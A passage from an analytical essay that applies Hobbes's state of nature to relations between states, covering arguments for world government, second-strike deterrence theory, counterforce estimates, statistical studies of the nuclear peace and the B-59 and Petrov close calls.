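Newark's records fit this picture but don't prove it. Victims almost never had guns with them when the police arrived, and many who had access to a gun weren't carrying it when they were attacked, much as in Gat's raids. Police attributed three murders to disputes in 2000 and 36 in 2006. Murders with an unknown motive fell from 27 to 11, so better record-keeping may explain some of that increase. The police also had no category for fear. O'Flaherty and Sethi think that weaker policing and prosecution and a smaller prison population could account for a large part of the rise in murders, and that fear explains much of the rest. They infer the role of fear from the part of the rise that the other causes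 don't explain.

### Solitary people and members of groups

None of the societies in this evidence consisted of solitary people, so the claim that such people could not deter one another still rests on Hobbes's argument, with some support from Gat's raids and the unarmed victims in Newark. It is fairer to say that they could not reliably deter one another. A solitary person could sometimes discourage an attacker by looking dangerous or moving away, but he could not count on retaliation after a successful surprise attack.

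People who belonged to families and clans could deter one another without a state. The Nuer had no ruler, but they could still punish a killer, even though the victim could no longer retaliate. This worked best among neighbours who knew who the killer was, needed each other and had an accepted way to end the quarrel. Between more distant groups, it gave way to open-ended feuds and, farther away still, to raiding. Hobbes was therefore right that small groups gave no general security, but he underestimated how much peace they could keep among neighbours.

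## Why did Hobbes think states were safer than individuals, and did nuclear weapons change that?

Hobbes wanted people to form a commonwealth, a state large and united enough to keep out invaders and hold its own subjects in awe, because small groups could not protect their members. But commonwealths have no higher authority over them, so they are in a state of nature with each other.

Hobbes accepted this and even used it as evidence. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he expected readers to doubt that the war of every man against every man had ever happened, so he gave three examples, which the Pomona College notes list as native Americans, societies in civil war, and international relations. He wrote that kings are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", keeping forts, garrisons and guns along their frontiers and spying on one another.

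But Hobbes thought the independence of sovereigns does not bring the misery that comes with the liberty of individuals, because sovereigns in this posture "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". Unlike Hobbes's solitary farmer, a farmer behind a guarded frontier can expect to harvest what he sows.

Bull reads this as a trade that Hobbes may have thought worth making, since the same sovereigns who threaten each other abroad make social life possible at home. Bull imagines all states miraculously agreeing to disarm. Each would still need enough armed men to keep order at home, and those men would soon matter in its relations with other states. States would threaten each other again, but few of us would prefer to live in a country with no police.

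Hobbes held that war between states is permanent and that people can live with it. He never suggested that sovereigns should submit to a common ruler, as individuals do. According to Bull, the idea of a covenant among sovereigns does not seem to have occurred to Hobbes, and the only universal kingdom he mentions is God's.

In *Continuity of Political Philosophy*, Naishtat suggests a reason why states don't submit to a common ruler as individuals do. An individual who submits is still an individual, with a private conscience, but a state that gave up its absolute liberty would cease to be a state. Naishtat concedes that states might need a pact even so. Bull points to a practical difference, which is that people form commonwealths partly to resist outsiders, and mankind as a whole has none.

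### Why states were harder to kill

Bull thinks the comparison has a deeper problem because states are very unlike persons. Hobbes's argument starts from the fact that anyone can kill anyone, and Bull gives two reasons why this was not true of states.

The first is that states are less vulnerable. Besides Spinoza's remark that a man must sleep and a state need not, Bull relies on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Clausewitz observed that war is always a series of blows, never a single instantaneous one, and that each side can reconsider between them. He also thought that the results of war are never absolute, so a defeated state may treat its defeat as "a passing evil that can be remedied". Poland's neighbours divided the last of its territory among themselves in 1795, but it became a state again in 1918, a recovery that is impossible for a man who has been killed.

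The second reason is that states are unequally vulnerable. Great powers are safer than small ones, and islands have at times been safer than countries with land frontiers. Between the world wars, people compared Canada to a "fireproof house", while Belgium was much more exposed to attack. Bull regards this inequality as a basic condition of whatever order states have achieved.

David Gauthier, one of the philosophers who read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, had made a similar point in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). In a passage Naishtat quotes, he says that the state of nations "proves tolerable because it lacks the fundamental equality" that Hobbes found among individuals. The strongest state could destroy the weakest, but not the other way around.

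Inequality can make anarchy easier to bear because it removes one of Hobbes's reasons to attack. A great power has little to fear from a weak neighbour, so it has no need to strike first in self-defence. The weak neighbour has plenty to fear but would gain nothing by striking. Greed and glory remain as motives, and the great power can act on them at little risk. Gauthier's account therefore better explains why the strong put up with the state of nations than why the weak did. The state of nations was arguably not "tolerable" for Belgium when Germany invaded it in 1914.

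### Did Hobbes intend a strict comparison?

Bull and Gauthier both treat the comparison between persons and states as one that Hobbes made and that partly fails. The historian Noel Malcolm, in *What Hobbes Really Said*, denies that Hobbes ever meant it strictly. Textbooks on international relations, he says, present Hobbes as an extreme realist who thought that states behave exactly like individuals in the state of nature, and then refute him on three grounds:

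- States are not equal as individuals are.
- An individual has one supreme evil to avoid, which is death. A state has no such clear equivalent, since it may survive terrible destruction or disappear because its citizens cheerfully vote to merge with a neighbour.
- If the parallel held, states would have to set up a world government, which Hobbes never recommended.

On the first ground, Malcolm replies that when Hobbes says the weak can kill the strong, he includes killing with the help of allies, and weak states can have allies too. But his main reply is that Hobbes uses equality specifically to prove that individuals without a state live under a constant threat to their existence. Once people have formed a state, that threat ends, and they have much less reason to threaten people in other states. On this reading, that is why Hobbes prescribed a sovereign for individuals but not for states.

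Malcolm also points to pages of *Leviathan* that most modern readers skip. A person in the state of nature must put survival first, but a sovereign is responsible for the "safety of the people", by which Hobbes meant the "contentments of life" as well as bare preservation. He therefore recommended trade agreements and defensive alliances, and ridiculed rulers who made war for glory. In Malcolm's reading, Hobbes was cautious and expected states to be suspicious and sometimes to fight, but not to fight for their lives every day.

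Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, argues that equality leads individuals to distrust and attack one another but discourages war between states of similar size whose subjects are similarly obedient. Neither state can expect to win. Jaede calls this equality between states artificial, since people create it by forming states.

Jaede's best evidence is a late dialogue by Hobbes between a philosopher and a student of the common law. Hobbes says there that mutual fear may keep commonwealths "quiet for a time", but that they will invade one another "upon every visible advantage". The most visible advantage, he adds, comes when one nation obeys its king and the other does not. The peace he describes therefore lasts only until one side looks weak. This is about as close as Hobbes comes to a theory of deterrence between states, and Jaede is piecing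 that theory together from scattered remarks.

Jaede holds that states were safe because they were equal, which seems to contradict Gauthier's view that they were safe because they were unequal. I think both can be right, because they mean different abilities. Gauthier means an equal ability to kill, such as two men have when either could stab the other in his sleep. Jaede means an equal ability to withstand attack, such as two kingdoms have when neither army could quickly beat the other. Neither side has much to gain by moving first if both can withstand an attack, but if they can only kill each other, whoever moves first may win outright.

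Jaede also points out that the death of a state was quite different from the death of a person. A conquered people could usually expect to outlive its state. Hobbes held that when an enemy wins a final victory, the commonwealth is dissolved and its subjects are free to submit to the conqueror in return for their lives. The conqueror has a reason to accept, because he wants subjects to rule. The sovereign himself is the person most at risk in a war. Hobbes knew of exceptions, and his history of the English Civil War mentions that Cromwell killed or exterminated a great part of the Irish.

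### The nuclear argument for a world government

Thermonuclear weapons weakened every one of these assurances. One side could now deliver something close to the single blow that Clausewitz had thought impossible. The dead of a bombed city could not submit to the winner, and the loss of a whole people would not be a passing evil. Bull notes that the weapons also seemed to make states more equal, since a small state with a few missiles could do terrible harm to a large one. According to Jaede, commentators on Hobbes were already asking by 1957 whether the spread of nuclear weapons might eventually make states equally vulnerable.

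If it did, one could turn Hobbes's reasoning on states themselves. Gregory Kavka, who divided Hobbes's individuals into dominators and moderates, named this the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). He attributes it to a number of recent writers who thought that, in a world with nuclear weapons, "an international analogue of Hobbes's argument" shows that a world government is necessary. One can set it out in three steps:

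1. Individuals who can kill one another, with no power over them, are so insecure that they have good reason to submit to a sovereign.
2. Nuclear states can destroy one another, with no power over them.
3. Nuclear states therefore have good reason to submit to a sovereign.

As Kavka summarises it, Hobbes's original case for government rested on prosperity as well as security, because people who cannot trust each other cannot cooperate. The prosperity argument applies poorly to states, since they trade with each other and their subjects go on working behind the frontier, as Hobbes said in the gladiators passage. So the nuclear version of the case has to rest almost entirely on the danger of attack.

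Kavka did not accept the conclusion. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he compared deterrence with five alternatives, including world government, which he thought plainly unrealistic. He also rejected one-sided disarmament because of the Soviet threat. Mutual disarmament was the only alternative he thought promising in the long run, and he was willing to defend deterrence in the meantime if the governments practising it were sincerely working towards that.

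Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, would reply that disarming together requires a world government, so it is no easier than founding one. He cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who told a US Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective overall disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government". Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few could be decisive against a country that had given up its own. No government will disarm because others promise to do the same, so some authority must be able to inspect every country and overpower any that cheats.

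Craig therefore defends what he calls a Weberian world state, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. At a minimum, it would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and stop anyone from building more. Several states hold thermonuclear weapons and nobody can prevent their use, which he thinks points to a nuclear war eventually. He had argued in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that only such a government could solve global problems, though not easily.

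The strength of this argument depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 63% and would keep rising towards certainty. If the yearly chance began at 1% but halved every ten years, the total chance would never exceed about 18%, however much time passed. Nobody knows the real numbers. Craig in effect assumes the risk will not shrink fast enough, while those who would rather manage deterrence think treaties and experience can keep reducing it.

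A world state would have its own risks. Aleksandar Pavković (2015), commenting on work by the political theorist Luis Cabrera, discusses the worry that rapid unification for the sake of nuclear safety could cause endemic secession. If a breakaway region seized some of the warheads, the danger would be a nuclear civil war instead of a nuclear war between states. Daniel Deudney, Craig's main opponent, objects that a tyrannical world state could kill its citizens with nobody outside to stop it. He prefers a web of institutions in which states restrain one another. Craig calls the fear of tyranny justified, but he thinks that the United States would in practice run Deudney's scheme and that Russia and China would refuse to join.

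The one serious official attempt had already failed over the same question of who would be in charge. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The final version, the Baruch Plan, let the Americans keep their bombs and information until a full inspection system was working. Under the plan, the United Nations Security Council could punish violators, and no member could veto the punishment. Stalin, who already had a secret atomic project that the Americans knew about, would have been submitting to an authority staffed and armed mostly by his rival. Craig thinks there was no chance he would agree.

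The Americans did not trust the Soviets either. An earlier draft had offered to hand over materials and knowledge gradually, and Truman's advisers thought even that too risky. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough. Hobbes's individuals face the same problem. Each would be safer under a common ruler but has to lay down his weapons before he can be sure that the others will. Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words, and critics have long asked how people who believe this could make the first covenant.

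Craig's history supports his claim that nothing weaker than a world state would have satisfied the superpowers, but it also gives strong reasons to doubt that they would ever have created one. He answers that the great powers must compromise before a nuclear war, because the survivors might recognize the need for a world government too late.

### Why the danger did not drive states to a ruler

The superpowers did not form a world government, and Bull observed that nuclear weapons had made many people more willing to live without one. Craig agrees about what happened, writing that after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the two governments found that mutual assured destruction was an easier way to avoid nuclear war than giving up their sovereignty.

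Bull was reporting a widespread opinion, and people may feel safe when they are not. But if step 1 of the argument applied to nuclear states as it does to individuals, we would expect their governments to have become more desperate as their weapons improved. Each could have tried to destroy the other while it still could, or looked for a ruler to protect it. They did neither, although American policy in the first years included plans for international control.

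Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, thought the danger of nuclear war itself explained why states avoid it. Diskaya summarises his reasoning in *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma*. A government unsure of winning a conventional war may still gamble on starting one, but a government that starts a nuclear war is unsure whether it will survive. Waltz was so confident of this that he criticised efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Craig places him at the opposite extreme from people who want a world state, though both start from the fact that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone in it.

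Hobbes's individuals also knew that a fight might kill them, and in his account this knowledge made them attack. Waltz's claim, however, is that war is discouraged by second-strike arsenals, which can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A dead man cannot hit back, but a state can keep its missiles away from the cities where its people live. Nuclear weapons made the people of the superpowers as easy to kill as Hobbes's individuals. The case for a world government depends heavily on whether these weapons also made it possible to destroy a superpower's means of retaliation.

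## Why could neither superpower win by striking first, and did that keep the peace?

By the late 1960s each superpower could have killed tens of millions of people in the other's cities, but neither could have destroyed the other's means of retaliation. Cities are large and fixed, and no defence could stop a heavy missile attack on them, but missiles are small enough to bury under concrete or carry in a submarine. Any first strike would have left weapons that could punish the attacker, so *r*, the chance of punishment in the simple model of Hobbes's individuals, was close to 1. For a man attacked asleep and alone, it was close to zero.

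Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that states with vulnerable weapons face the same danger as Schelling's gunfighters. If two countries can each destroy most of the other's forces in a surprise strike, both have a reason to attack, "if only for fear that if one does not, the other will".

### Building a force that could strike second

Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the assumption of most commentators in the 1950s that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared two such countries to scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter, one of the RAND analysts who had studied how American bombers would fare in a surprise attack, complained that people counted the weapons each side had before a war instead of those that would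 still work after an attack. One outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Somebody must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must have the range to reach the enemy.
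5. They must get past his fighters and missile defences.
6. They must destroy their targets even if he has built shelters or moved people away.

An attacker can study these hurdles for years and attack on the day his victim is least prepared for one of them. Wohlstetter therefore distrusted relying on any single remedy.

*Dispersal* means spreading bombers over many bases so that the enemy needs more weapons. It helps up to a point, but the enemy can usually add a missile more cheaply than the defender can add a base. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers, cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that one missile costing about $16 million might destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

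*Hardening* means putting weapons in shelters or underground silos strong enough to withstand a nearby explosion. Wohlstetter thought it could work well for the coming Minuteman missile, which crews could also disperse and keep ready to fire. But the value of hardening depends on the accuracy of the enemy's missiles, which the defender does not control and may not know.

*Warning* lets bombers take off before enemy bombs land. It was fairly reliable against enemy bombers approaching bases deep inside the United States, much less reliable against intercontinental missiles, and nearly useless against missiles launched from a submarine offshore. Wohlstetter found from congressional hearings that American bombers flew about 31 hours a month, or 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air, ready for combat.

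Submarines survive a first strike best because an attacker cannot aim at what it cannot find. Wohlstetter accepted this but doubted that Polaris, the American missile submarine then under development, could meet the other requirements for deterrence. An enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the headquarters that sent the orders. The missiles were also small and inaccurate, so they might fail against a population in good shelters.

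After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States agreed to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, but this added weapons without securing its ability to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. The missiles were within constant reach of a huge Soviet force. Their liquid oxygen could not stay in the tanks for long, so crews could not keep them ready to fire, and two governments might have to agree before anyone launched one. An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine accepted Wohlstetter's point that deterrence depends on the force that would survive an attack, but concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming". That does not follow from his argument, because even a huge force is easy to destroy if it sits on a few exposed airfields.

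Wohlstetter also questioned whether the Soviet leaders would regard retaliation as fatal. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing over 20 million people in the Second World War. If its leaders expected a weakened American reply to kill fewer people than that, and thought they were about to be attacked anyway, striking first might look like the smaller risk.

During the 1960s both governments did most of what he had asked for. They put missiles in hardened silos, sent others to sea in submarines, and built better warning and communication systems. By the late 1960s, according to *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015), both sides had forces that could withstand a first strike.

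### How many weapons would survive

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything except a hit close enough to put them inside the crater, the chance that even one would survive the whole attack was about one in a million.

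His ten thousand missiles against ten bases come to a thousand per base. If every missile has the same independent chance *k* of destroying the bomber at its base, the bomber survives with probability (1 − *k*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To get Wohlstetter's answer, *k* has to be only about 1.6%, so the missiles could miss more than 98% of the time and still destroy all ten bombers. The table uses the same formula to show how many of the ten would survive on average against smaller attacks and better missiles.

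| Chance that one missile destroys its bomber | 100 missiles | 1,000 missiles | 10,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.0 | almost none |
| 16% | 1.7 | almost none | almost none |
| Zero, because nobody can find the bomber | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Making missiles ten times as effective does roughly as much damage as building ten times as many. Only the bottom row is safe from both, which is why submarines mattered so much. The formula is too simple because it ignores that a single flaw, such as a wrong map, could make all the missiles miss together, that bombers could escape by taking off in time, and that surviving forces would still face Wohlstetter's other hurdles.

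### Why the superpowers agreed to limit their defences

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their own people undefended against ballistic missiles. Each could defend only two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of its own missiles, with no more than a hundred interceptors at each. Two years later they cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down after a few months.

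The treaty makes sense because a modest missile defence is nearly useless to a country that is attacked first but could be decisive for one that strikes first. Suppose a country has a hundred interceptors and each stops one warhead. If the enemy fires a thousand warheads, nine hundred get through. If the country strikes first and leaves the enemy only a hundred warheads, none get through. An enemy who sees such a defence being built therefore has reason to fear a first strike, and to build more missiles or consider attacking before the defence is finished.

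Shelters have the same effect. Wohlstetter calculated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton warheads if they had no shelters, about sixty if their shelters could resist a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, and possibly over a thousand if the shelters were in deep rock. A government that could shelter its whole population could withstand an attack, and would therefore have less to fear from launching one.

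The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had resisted this reasoning when the Americans presented it in 1967, since he saw nothing wrong with a country defending itself. The superpowers never followed it completely. Another 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A country with a thousand missiles carrying three warheads each could aim two warheads at every one of a thousand enemy silos and still have a third of its missiles left, so multiple warheads restored some of the advantage of striking first. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, saying it needed them against smaller nuclear states.

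### How safe were the retaliatory forces?

Waltz's example of how carelessly countries went to war before nuclear weapons is the Crimean War of the 1850s, which Britain and France blundered into because they expected an easy victory. With nuclear weapons, the closer a country comes to a big victory, the more it risks its own destruction. Waltz added that new technology rarely upsets the nuclear balance. A better battleship made older ones obsolete because battleships fight each other, but older missiles remain useful because they do not have to fight newer ones.

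Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who did much to develop the theory of the nuclear revolution, reached a similar conclusion. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that nuclear retaliation has the same effect as a very strong defence because it makes an attack pointless, even though it cannot stop one. He later argued that neither superpower could win a war against the other, whatever its planners wrote. He thought states would also be cautious about smaller fights. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) cites his view that a challenger could never be sure that a limited conflict "would remain under control".

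American planners, however, did not act as if victory were impossible. Amadae shows that the targets in the American war plan included Soviet nuclear forces from 1962 onwards, even while official policy was "assured destruction", the ability to kill a third of the Soviet population in a second strike. Nixon approved a wider range of limited strikes in 1974, and Carter signed a directive in 1980 to prepare the country to fight a long nuclear war. Amadae says no superpower can keep the upper hand over another, and blames the attempt on a theory of rational choice that made mutual restraint look foolish.

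Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, think the planners were responding to a real vulnerability. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that retaliatory forces have been easier to destroy than Waltz and Jervis supposed, and are becoming easier still. During the Cold War, the US Navy used underwater microphones and its own attack submarines to track many Soviet missile submarines, sometimes without the Soviets knowing. Missiles have also become more accurate. Lieber and Press estimate that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance by 2017. For a submarine-launched missile, they estimate that the chance rose from 9% to 80%.

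If an attacker aims two warheads at each of a thousand silos, about 212 silos survive when each warhead has a 54% chance of destroying its target, about 68 when the chance is 74%, and only 40 when it is 80%. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall 2007) suggests that, by the optimists' reasoning, about 200 warheads would be enough for Russia and the United States to deter each other. By that measure, the surviving silos alone would have been just enough in 1985 but would fall well short today.

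In a 2006 article, Lieber and Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. This result depended on Russia not launching its missiles before the attack arrived, and on the poor state of its forces at the time, with few submarines at sea and gaps in its warning system. Russia has since modernised its forces.

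The disagreement is partly about how much certainty an attacker needs. An attack that destroyed 95% of a thousand warheads would still leave fifty. Rendall describes the optimists' reply that fear of retaliation is enough to deter a leader, even without certainty. So Lieber and Press can be right that retaliatory forces had serious weaknesses, and Waltz can be right that no sane leader would have attacked in the hope of exploiting them. Lieber and Press's evidence counts more strongly against the idea that retaliatory forces, once survivable, stay that way. States have to keep rebuilding these forces as missiles and sensors improve, and a poorer country may not manage to.

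### Have nuclear-armed states fought each other less?

If survivable retaliation prevents war, pairs of nuclear states ought to fight less than other pairs. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested this statistically on all pairs of countries. He found that the odds of war fall sharply when both countries have nuclear weapons, and that wars and smaller disputes become more likely when only one does. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in low-level disputes.

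Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran the analysis with his data and code. Bell and Miller (2013) report that they could reproduce his results but that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In their 2015 article in the same journal, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, they note that earlier work made nuclear pairs appear 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without the weapons. They also found that nuclear pairs were no more prone to small clashes, after allowing for how often the two countries had fought before they got the bomb.

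"Not significantly" means that the evidence does not establish an effect, not that the weapons have none. Bailo and Goldsmith's figures for 1954 to 2010 show how little evidence there is. A pair-year is one pair of countries observed for one year. The conflict level is a scale Bailo and Goldsmith built from the seriousness of military disputes, and the worst case in their data scored 7.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
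|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

If nuclear rivals would have gone to war once every hundred pair-years without the weapons, a high rate invented for illustration, we would expect about eleven wars in 1,115 pair-years. If there were none, the weapons might have cut the rate by a factor of 2.7 million, but a factor of twenty would also leave a better than even chance of seeing no war. If the original rate was one war in a thousand pair-years, we would expect only about one war without the weapons, and we could not tell from the record whether they had any effect. The estimated effect depends mostly on which pairs without nuclear weapons we use for comparison.

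Bailo and Goldsmith's main objection to both studies is that most countries have no quarrel with each other, so including pairs such as Botswana and Costa Rica makes the world without nuclear weapons look very peaceful. The nuclear pairs are just as mixed. Twenty-five of the 44 had no conflict at all, including allies such as France and Britain. India and Pakistan account for more than a quarter of the conflict among nuclear pairs but only 21 of the 1,115 pair-years.

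Bailo and Goldsmith instead studied three hostile pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They tested the stability–instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons increase conventional fighting by making all-out war seem unlikely. Using a method called *synthetic control*, they compared each pair with a weighted mixture of other pairs that together resembled it before it became nuclear, and then tracked how the two diverged. Only one of the three cases fitted the paradox.

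Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds more support for the paradox. His data set records how stable each nuclear balance was, not only who had the weapons. When one side had an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war became much less likely. If he is right, some of the restraint between nuclear states comes from the fear that their balance is unsafe, and a very secure second strike may make conventional war more likely. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) instead attributes the mixed results to researchers overlooking indirect conflicts, such as those in which the superpowers backed opposite sides.

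Individual cases have not settled the matter either. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain posts near Kargil in Indian Kashmir, and India fought for weeks to get them back. More than a thousand people died. India did not send troops across the line that divides Kashmir, and Bailo and Goldsmith describe two experts' explanations. Šumit Ganguly credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons, while Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief of the time, who said that the government wanted the world on its side. *Conditional restraint*, from Stanford's security studies centre, CISAC, also denies that Kargil was a case of nuclear deterrence.

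Nuclear weapons do not prevent all fighting between the states that own them. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counts only two direct fights between nuclear-armed states, the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969 and Kargil. Soviet pilots also secretly fought Americans over Korea, and India and Pakistan have fought again since. The Nautilus Institute lists military crises between India and Pakistan in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, but partly credits nuclear deterrence with preventing a full-scale war. No two nuclear states have yet fought a war that threatened to destroy either of them, but few pairs could have, so this is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent such wars.

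### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The crew were exhausted, the air was foul and they had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Accounts differ on the details, including how close Savitsky came to firing.

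Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a war, and Waltz cites their caution in this crisis as proof of what nuclear weapons do. But their caution did not directly control what a captain did when he could not reach his government. Submarines are hard to destroy because they stay hidden underwater, but this also makes them hard to command, the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles. B-59 was not one of the missile submarines meant for retaliation, but it carried a nuclear weapon and was out of contact. Four submarines had sailed together, and Arkhipov was on B-59 partly by chance.

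On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

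Petrov's first reason depended on survivable retaliation. Five missiles made no sense as an attack because they could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. A state whose weapons can survive an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Petrov was lucky that the false alarm showed so few missiles, since his reasoning would have been much less reassuring if the screen had shown five hundred. It is hard to tell how near the world came to war, because he did not control any weapons and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him.

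Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two. Rendall, who cites this, thinks that 1% a year is a reasonable guess for the Cold War as a whole, and that a few decades of peace are too short a period to test any such figure. The arithmetic supports the second claim. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and dissolved 42 years later, in 1991. The chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war was 96% if the annual risk was 0.1%, 66% if it was 1%, and still about 12% if it was 5%. The peaceful outcome is therefore strong evidence only against the highest estimates. Waltz mocked such calculations, pointing out that the novelist C. P. Snow had declared in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was a statistical certainty. Snow was wrong, but his error is poor evidence that the risk was close to zero.

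### Other explanations of the long peace

Historians call the absence of war between the great powers since 1945 the "long peace". Nautilus magazine lists nuclear deterrence, democratization, economic pacts and the United Nations as possible causes, and also the possibility that the peace is a statistical fluke. Democratization cannot explain much about a dictatorship such as the Soviet Union, and the superpowers traded little with each other.

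Bell and Miller offer explanations that fit the superpowers better. A conventional war between great powers would have been enormously destructive, as both had learned between 1941 and 1945. Most nuclear states are also far apart. The United States and the Soviet Union had no disputed land border, and neither wanted to conquer the other's territory. Waltz himself divided the credit between nuclear weapons and a world with just two great powers, which he thought less prone to misjudgment than one with several. These two conditions appeared at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the Cold War alone how much each contributed.

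The peace of the 1950s is the hardest to explain by survivable retaliation alone. Few Soviet weapons could reach the United States, and those that could were vulnerable to attack on the ground. Some American officers argued for a preventive war while the advantage lasted, but both Truman and Eisenhower refused. The Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response, and a few Soviet bombers might have reached the United States. The two presidents also had moral and political reasons not to start a war that would have killed millions. None of these reasons depended on the secure forces Wohlstetter was calling for, so a peace of sorts existed before the superpowers had finished building them. Once both sides had those forces, even a leader without Eisenhower's scruples would have had a strong reason not to attack.

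## Why does deterrence need few players who can be identified?

Submarines and silos let each superpower hit back after a first strike, but a government also has to know whom to hit. In the Cold War this was seldom in doubt, because a large missile attack on the United States could only have come from the Soviet Union, and radar would have tracked it. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, describes a harder case considered in the 1960s, in which communists backed by Beijing might smuggle a nuclear bomb into the United States and set it off. Analysts concluded that China was unlikely to try this because the Americans would respond with a devastating nuclear attack.

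That conclusion assumes that the Americans would have traced the bomb to China. Tracing is easier when there are few players, but having few players and being able to identify them are separate advantages. A government may have only three suspects for a theft of military secrets and still be unable to tell which one is responsible. A police force may hold the fingerprints of a million people, and some of them will still commit crimes.

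### Many people, each unlikely to attack

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently has a 0.1% chance of using them in any year. The chance that at least one state uses them that year is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%.

Suppose that a million people could do the same amount of harm, and that each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. Each person is a thousand times less likely to attack than each state. But the chance that none of them attacks is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. To lower that to the 0.9% of the nine states, each person's yearly chance would have to be about one in 110 million. For comparison, even a very peaceful country such as Japan has a few murders a year for every million people, though hardly any murderers would want to kill thousands of strangers.

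Whether attackers decide independently matters much more for the million people than for the nine states. However the decisions are connected, the chance that somebody attacks lies between the largest individual chance and the sum of all the individual chances. That range is 0.1% to 0.9% for the states, but one in a million to certainty for the million people. If the million people would all attack only in the same rare circumstances, such as a nationwide panic, the yearly risk would be tiny, although the attack would be far worse.

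The average also doesn't show who the attackers are. If ten people in a population of a million each have a 10% chance of attacking and the rest are harmless, the chance of at least one attack is about 65%. A threat of punishment could restrain the other 999,990 people without lowering that chance. With nine governments, diplomats and spies can study each one and learn what would restrain it.

A society can tolerate many possible attackers if each can do only limited harm. Newark survived even though the threat of prison often failed there, but a single failure of deterrence between the superpowers could have been catastrophic. So the more damage one player can do, the fewer players there can be for deterrence to work.

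A large number of possible attackers mainly gives deterrence many more chances to fail. It does not create the temptation to strike first that vulnerable weapons create for Schelling's gunfighters, because killing one of a million possible attackers removes only a tiny part of the danger.

### When the victim cannot name the attacker

In the simple model of Hobbes's individuals, *r* is the chance that someone punishes the attacker. For two parties on their own, it is the product of two other chances:

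*r* = (1 − *q*) × *a*

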